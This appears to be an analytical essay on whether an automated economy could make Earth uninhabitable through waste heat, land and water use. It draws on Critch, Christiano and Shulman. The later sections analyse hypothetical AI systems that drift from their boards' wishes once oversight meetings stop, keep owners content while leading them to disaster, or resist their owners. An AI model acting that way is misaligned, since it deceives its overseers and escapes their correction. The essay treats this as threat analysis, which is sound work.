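I give the second conclusion more weight when estimating probability. A figure such as 1 in 100,000 describes one gas, emitted by people who stop when they can no longer afford to continue, so it is almost no guide to the chance of a different disaster with different producers. The first conclusion is still useful for testing a particular scenario, because it shows how much a pollutant has to do to kill everyone. Hadshar reports that some forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued that AI systems might make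 the Earth uninhabitable by changing the environment to suit themselves, for instance by making it colder. Others replied that killing people in remote places would be expensive and bring AI systems little benefit. That reply counts against a deliberate attack, but a firm that cooled the whole planet for its machines could kill people in remote places without having to seek them out.

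## Whether producers need a living planet

Oil companies and steelworks cannot run without people, and people need breathable air, fresh water, farmland and a tolerable climate. An AI-run economy might not need these things, which could make it more dangerous than the fossil fuel industry has been. How much more dangerous depends on how far needing a living planet has kept human producers from damaging it.

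### What has biosphere dependence prevented?

In principle, the need for a living planet restrains a coal company through everyone the company deals with. Its executives breathe the same air as its neighbours, its miners work more slowly in extreme heat, and its customers have less to spend on electricity when a failed harvest makes bread expensive. Voters can elect a government that shuts the company down. Insurers can refuse to cover houses in places that flood or burn too often, and without insurance a buyer usually can't get a mortgage.

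For carbon dioxide, most of these pressures have been weak. The fuel ExxonMobil sells each year emits roughly half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which does about $95 billion of damage at $190 per tonne. If all 8.2 billion people bore an equal share, each would lose about $12, much of it after the present executives have died. ExxonMobil pays its chief executive tens of millions of dollars a year. He needs the biosphere as much as anybody, but his share of the damage gives him almost no reason to sell less oil.

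Failed harvests and the loss of insurance have mostly hurt people other than the emitters. In 2010 a heatwave and drought destroyed about a third of Russia's grain harvest, and the government banned grain exports but did not restrict oil and gas production. State Farm, California's largest home insurer, stopped accepting new customers there in 2023, partly because of wildfires and partly because rebuilding had become expensive. Homeowners bore the cost of that decision. Some European insurers have also stopped covering new coal mines, which puts pressure on the producer, though a state-owned coal company can often get insurance in its own country.

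The restraint has worked better where the harm came quickly and reached the people who made the rules, as it did with the smog in London and Beijing. It could fail completely where the rule-makers lived elsewhere. In the 1960s Soviet planners in Moscow, some 2,000 kilometres from the Aral Sea, began irrigating cotton with water from the rivers that fed it. They expected the lake, then the world's fourth largest, to shrink and thought the cotton was worth more. By 2007 it covered about a tenth of its former area, most of the fishing industry had gone, and the wind blew salt and pesticides over the remaining towns.

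So human emitters have behaved much as if they didn't need the biosphere, and replacing them with machines might change little about the first few degrees of warming. The difference would come later, if warming began to ruin the countries that cause most of it. Their leaders would suffer too and would have the power to act. If they did nothing, hungry workers and bankrupt customers would burn less fuel anyway. Nobody knows how well these two checks would work for a whole planet, because warming has never gone that far. Neither would apply to producers that needed nothing from the biosphere.

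### What people and machines need

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | The body starts to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C or less | Data centres usually take in air at 18 to 27 °C, but some equipment tolerates 45 °C |
| Oxygen | The highest permanent town, in Peru, has about half the sea-level amount | Electronics need none, but gas and coal power stations do |
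| Fresh water | About 3 litres a day to drink, and roughly 3,000 to grow a day's food | Chip factories need very pure water; data centres can be cooled without using any up |
| Food | About 100 watts of energy, nearly all from farms | Electricity |
| Storms | Shelter, and help afterwards | Shelter, working power lines and spare parts |

In Critch's story, the machines use up farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. Oxygen is the least plausible of these. The air holds about 1,200 trillion tonnes of it, and each tonne of carbon combines with 2.67 tonnes of oxygen when it burns. If people burned 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, the high estimate of what they could recover from fossil fuels, the share of the oxygen they consumed would be

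3 × 2.67 ÷ 1,200 = 0.7 per cent

A person would lose about as much oxygen by climbing a 60-metre hill. Rusting iron would take longer to deplete the oxygen. Removing half of it would require about 1,400 trillion tonnes of iron, which is 700,000 years of steel production at today's rate. An industry a thousand times larger would still need 700 years.

It would also be hard to deprive people of drinking water if they had electricity and lived near the sea. Removing the salt from 1,000 litres of sea water takes about 3 kilowatt-hours, and a year's drinking water for one person takes slightly more. People are most vulnerable through their food supply, because the crops that feed one person need about a thousand times as much water as that person drinks, as well as land.

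During a severe drought in 2021, Taiwan's government cut off irrigation to about a fifth of the island's irrigated farmland so that homes and factories, including chip factories, would have enough water. It compensated the farmers, and Taiwan could import food. If machines took water and land from farmers everywhere, countries could not replace the lost food with imports.

### What would end AI's dependence on people?

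Today's AI systems depend on the biosphere through the people who build and repair their hardware. The chipmaker TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, and each of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines contains over 100,000 parts. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina, whose mines supply most of the very pure quartz used to make silicon for chips. The mines soon reopened and manufacturers had stocks, so the disruption to chip production was slight. But if everybody disappeared tomorrow, most power stations would stop within days, shutting down the AI systems too.

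To survive on an uninhabitable Earth, machines would have to run the mines, smelters, chip factories, power stations and freight, and also repair one another. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides the path to this level of automation into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers. Then robots replace those workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines do the building.

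The first stage would make AI more dependent on people for a while. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would become twice as productive, firms would run three times as well, and twice as many people would do manual work. The extra workers would all need food, and an AI-run economy that poisoned its surroundings at this point would kill its own labour force.

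Producers would stop depending on a living planet during the second stage, if at all. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that the number of robots could then double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. One of its methods uses American factories, which each year produce goods worth about half as much as their own buildings and equipment. If all of that output went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years, and better management might halve that time. The other method is based on how long a robot would take to earn its own price at a good manual worker's wage.

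Both methods count money and leave out the specific parts a factory needs. A chip factory that lacks one lens cannot double its output, however cheap its labour. The report accepts that a single slow industry could hold back all the others. A doubling time of one year is therefore closer to a best case than a forecast, but even five years would be extremely fast for heavy industry.

### How machines could overheat the Earth without any carbon dioxide

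Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules, up 1.7 per cent in a year. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds and the Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the average flow of heat is

6 × 10²⁰ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) = 1.9 × 10¹³ watts

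1.9 × 10¹³ ÷ (5.1 × 10¹⁴) = 0.037 watts per square metre

Today's waste heat is tiny beside the 2.72 watts per square metre that people had added by 2019 through greenhouse gases and other changes, according to Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's latest full assessment. But waste heat grows with energy use, and using a hundred times as much energy would release 3.7 watts per square metre. Forster and colleagues estimate that doubling carbon dioxide traps 3.93 watts per square metre, give or take 0.47, and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. A hundredfold rise in energy use would therefore warm it by about as much. Energy use would rise that much in fewer than seven doublings, since seven doublings multiply it by 128.

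At a steady growth rate, the time needed is

years = ln(multiple) ÷ growth rate

The table adds two more severe thresholds. At about 1,100 times today's energy use, waste heat would add the extra 40 watts per square metre that could start a runaway greenhouse. The last column, based on calculations in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), shows when waste heat would bring the surface to 100 °C, which takes about 22,000 times today's energy use.

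| Growth in energy use | 100 times (like doubling CO2) | 1,100 times (possible runaway) | 22,000 times (100 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 460 years | 700 years | 1,000 years |
| 1.7% a year, as in 2025 | 270 years | 410 years | 590 years |
| 15% a year | 31 years | 47 years | 67 years |
| Doubling every year | 7 years | 10 years | 14 years |

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) applies similar reasoning to any Earth-like planet whose inhabitants keep increasing their energy use. It finds that growth of about 1 per cent a year could make the planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

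Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of 67 years is too short in that they apply the recent 15 per cent annual growth in AI's electricity use to all the world's energy use. Data centres accounted for only about 0.3 per cent of that total in 2025. If they alone grew by 15 per cent a year, they would need about 70 years to reach a hundred times today's world total. In other ways the estimate is too long, because it leaves out the greenhouse effect, which makes it harder for a hot planet to lose heat, and because people would die long before the sea boiled.

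The hundredfold figure is also based on heat spread evenly around the world, but people release most of it where they live. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives a world average of 0.028 watts per square metre for 2005, but 0.39 for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, 2009) reports climate simulations that include this uneven heat. Present levels and those projected for 2040 caused no clear continental-scale warming, but one scenario for 2100 warmed some continents by 0.4 to 0.9 °C.

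The source of the energy matters most. Fossil fuels could not supply a hundredfold increase for long, because all the recoverable carbon would last about three years at that rate. The carbon dioxide from burning it would also do more harm than the heat. Nobody yet sells electricity from nuclear fusion, but if the technology worked, the supply of fuel would not stop the growth. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, the sea holds enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to supply over 20 million times as much energy as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium together.

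Solar power is different because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. A panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it. Total heat rises only if the panel is darker than the surface it covers. A panel over a forest adds almost no heat. Pale desert sand might reflect 35 per cent of the sunlight and a panel 10 per cent, so for every 100 units of sunlight, the panel absorbs an extra 25 and generates perhaps 20 units of electricity. A panel there can therefore add slightly more heat than the electricity it produces, compared with about three times as much for a nuclear plant.

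At an average of 50 watts per square metre, solar panels would also have to cover about 38 million square kilometres to supply a hundred times today's energy. That is a quarter of all land and more than twice the area of the world's cropland. An AI-run economy that used solar power to avoid overheating the Earth could still leave people with too little land for food.

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, describes an economy that uses 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Even 5 per cent is about 500 times today's energy use, or a million watts per person. The accompanying article calls waste heat the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around and says it would pressure industry to move into space, since computer chips don't much need to be on Earth.

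Some companies are already planning for this. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. They present solar power in space as the obvious next step if demand keeps growing, though Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that could profit from it. Moving industry into space would protect people only if it happened before the heat on Earth became dangerous. In the fastest row of the table, there is less than a decade to do this.

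### The machine economy and the human economy

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch describes how industry might come to serve machines. He distinguishes a "machine economy", which makes and maintains machines, from a "human economy", which serves people. Mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight belong to the machine economy. The human economy includes health care, farming, education, entertainment and looking after the environment. At present the machine economy cannot run without the human one, because miners and lorry drivers need food and doctors. Critch fears that once machines do those jobs, the machine economy will grow and the human one will wither.

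He expects some people to help this along. "Successionism" is his word for accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He says successionists include people who are angry at humanity, people who see AI systems as its children, and people who care more about their own short-term goals. He compares this last group to oil company executives who do nothing to acknowledge or prevent global warming. His impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues is that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would accept human extinction for the sake of some other goal, though a proper survey might find something different.

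The comparison with oil executives supports one part of Critch's argument. They needed the biosphere and kept damaging it, so an AI executive who needs it might do the same. But an oil executive who was 60 in 1980 could expect to die before the worst of the warming, while Critch's successionists could not expect to die before the worst of what they caused. He gives this gradual route a further 50 per cent chance of causing extinction, with most of that chance falling between 2030 and 2040 and the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Somebody who tolerated this in 2035 would be accepting their own death within fifteen years, and probably their children's.

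Critch's dates also require very fast growth if waste heat is the cause. Energy use would have to rise a hundredfold between 2030 and 2045 to warm the planet by about 3 °C, doubling every two and a quarter years. At last year's rate, one doubling takes four decades. Critch also allows for pollution, resource depletion and war, which might kill people without such growth in energy use, but he does not work out how long any of them would take.

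To prevent this outcome, Critch wants people to act as a special interest group and keep the human economy rich and politically powerful. Governments could require human involvement in industry, and investors could back companies that serve people. Critch co-founded a health care company, so his support for this plan is financial as well as principled. Health care and farming would lobby to protect themselves, much as the oil industry did. But the oil industry could lobby well because it was rich and everyone needed its product. If machines needed nothing from farmers or doctors, health care and farming would have much less bargaining power.

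### Would machines protect the climate for their own sake?

Even an economy run by machines would benefit in some ways from a stable climate. Storms break power lines, rising seas flood ports and factories, and hotter air makes cooling more expensive. If cooling takes a fifth of a data centre's electricity, and each degree of warming increases the electricity needed for cooling by 3 per cent, then 3 °C of warming would raise the centre's total consumption by just under 2 per cent. A company could easily accept that increase in exchange for doubling its output, even though the same warming would be very dangerous for farm workers in South Asia.

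Competing automated firms would also have an incentive to free ride on each other's emissions cuts, as human emitters do, even if all of them preferred a cooler planet. AI systems might negotiate an agreement faster than governments have, but they would choose the temperature that suited the machines, and people would benefit only if they needed roughly the same one.

Keeping people alive might take so little of an AI-run economy's energy that machines would do it even if they cared very little about us. In an economy that used a hundred times today's energy, all the energy people now use would be 1 per cent of the total. Feeding people without farmland would take more. If 1 per cent of the electricity used by indoor lamps ended up as food, each person would need about 10,000 watts of lighting, and 8.2 billion people would need a little over four times the world's present energy use. That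 would still be less than half of 1 per cent of the energy used by an economy a thousand times larger than ours.

Keeping the Earth itself habitable could require producers to give up much more. Suppose people could tolerate 1 watt per square metre of waste heat, which would eventually cause about 0.8 °C of warming. Energy use that adds new heat could then grow to only 27 times today's level. An economy that would otherwise reach a thousand times today's level would have to give up 97 per cent of that energy, at least on Earth. Moving into space would turn this loss into a delay, because the rest of the solar system has, Shulman estimates, about two billion times as much sunlight and room to release heat. Machines that cared slightly about people would probably wait, but firms in a race might not, since any firm that waited would fall behind.

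### Why wouldn't the owners ask for food and oxygen?

All this assumes that machines decide for themselves what to do, but AI systems might obey their owners. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in the discussion under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, asking why the shareholders in Critch's story end up with nothing. If a company's AI serves its owners, and they are desperately short of food and oxygen, it should work as hard to get them these as it does to build factories. If it doesn't, Christiano argued, it has failed to do what its owners want, and competition between companies is not the root cause.

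Critch answered by describing how an obedient system could lead to that outcome. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board often, and the board corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down and rivals begin to skip theirs, so the board tells the system to continue without meetings. The system warns the directors that its decisions will drift away from what they want, and they accept this. Every board would prefer that all the companies keep their meetings, but the boards fail to agree on this, and competition law might prevent such an agreement. Critch also thinks obedience is a matter of degree. A system that gets 99.99 per cent of its decisions right will still get about a hundred wrong in every million.

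Christiano was not persuaded. To him, an AI that keeps its board content from day to day while leading it towards disaster is a central example of a system that does not serve its owners. He also doubted that companies which cared about people would lose much ground. Suppose the average investor saves 99 per cent of income and a more generous one saves 95. Christiano estimated that the generous investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share saved, the fall is even smaller:

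10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99 − 1) = 0.69

The generous investor would keep 69 per cent of their original share of a vastly larger economy, far more than enough to pay for food.

Critch replied that ruthless firms would spread by imitation. A country that cared about people but wanted more influence would find it easiest to invest in such firms or copy them, and the firms would then cooperate because they all wanted to produce more. Christiano asked why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better than their governments, when an American firm that gave its methods away would lose money. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge one another lower prices, but the two did not settle the matter.

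Christiano's argument is more convincing for a sudden shortage, because directors would notice that they were suffocating even without a scheduled meeting. Critch explains well why they would stop checking on their AI, but not why they could never start again. For that to happen, the AI would have to resist them, or the firms would have to have become too strong or too necessary to stop.

But Christiano's question is about owners, and most people own no shares in the companies that might do the damage. The richest tenth of Americans own roughly nine-tenths of the American shares held by households. ExxonMobil has served its shareholders well for decades, but this has not protected Tuvalu from rising seas. Similarly, perfectly obedient AI could keep its owners in cooled houses with food grown under lamps, while its factories took the land and water that everyone else depended on.

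By Shulman's figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about two-fifths of the world's output and have an even larger share of its AI and computing. Their governments already regulate companies over much smaller dangers than extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that they were about to die. Shulman expected the leaders to react as they do to the threat of nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, rather than as they have to climate change. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that countries would race each other to extinction this century by giving up control of their technology.

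Shulman argues that the leaders would act because they need the same air and food as everyone else. The history of pollution suggests he is right when a danger threatens them personally and soon. But if farmland disappeared first in poor countries, and the leaders could still buy food, the danger would look to them much more like climate change than like nuclear war.
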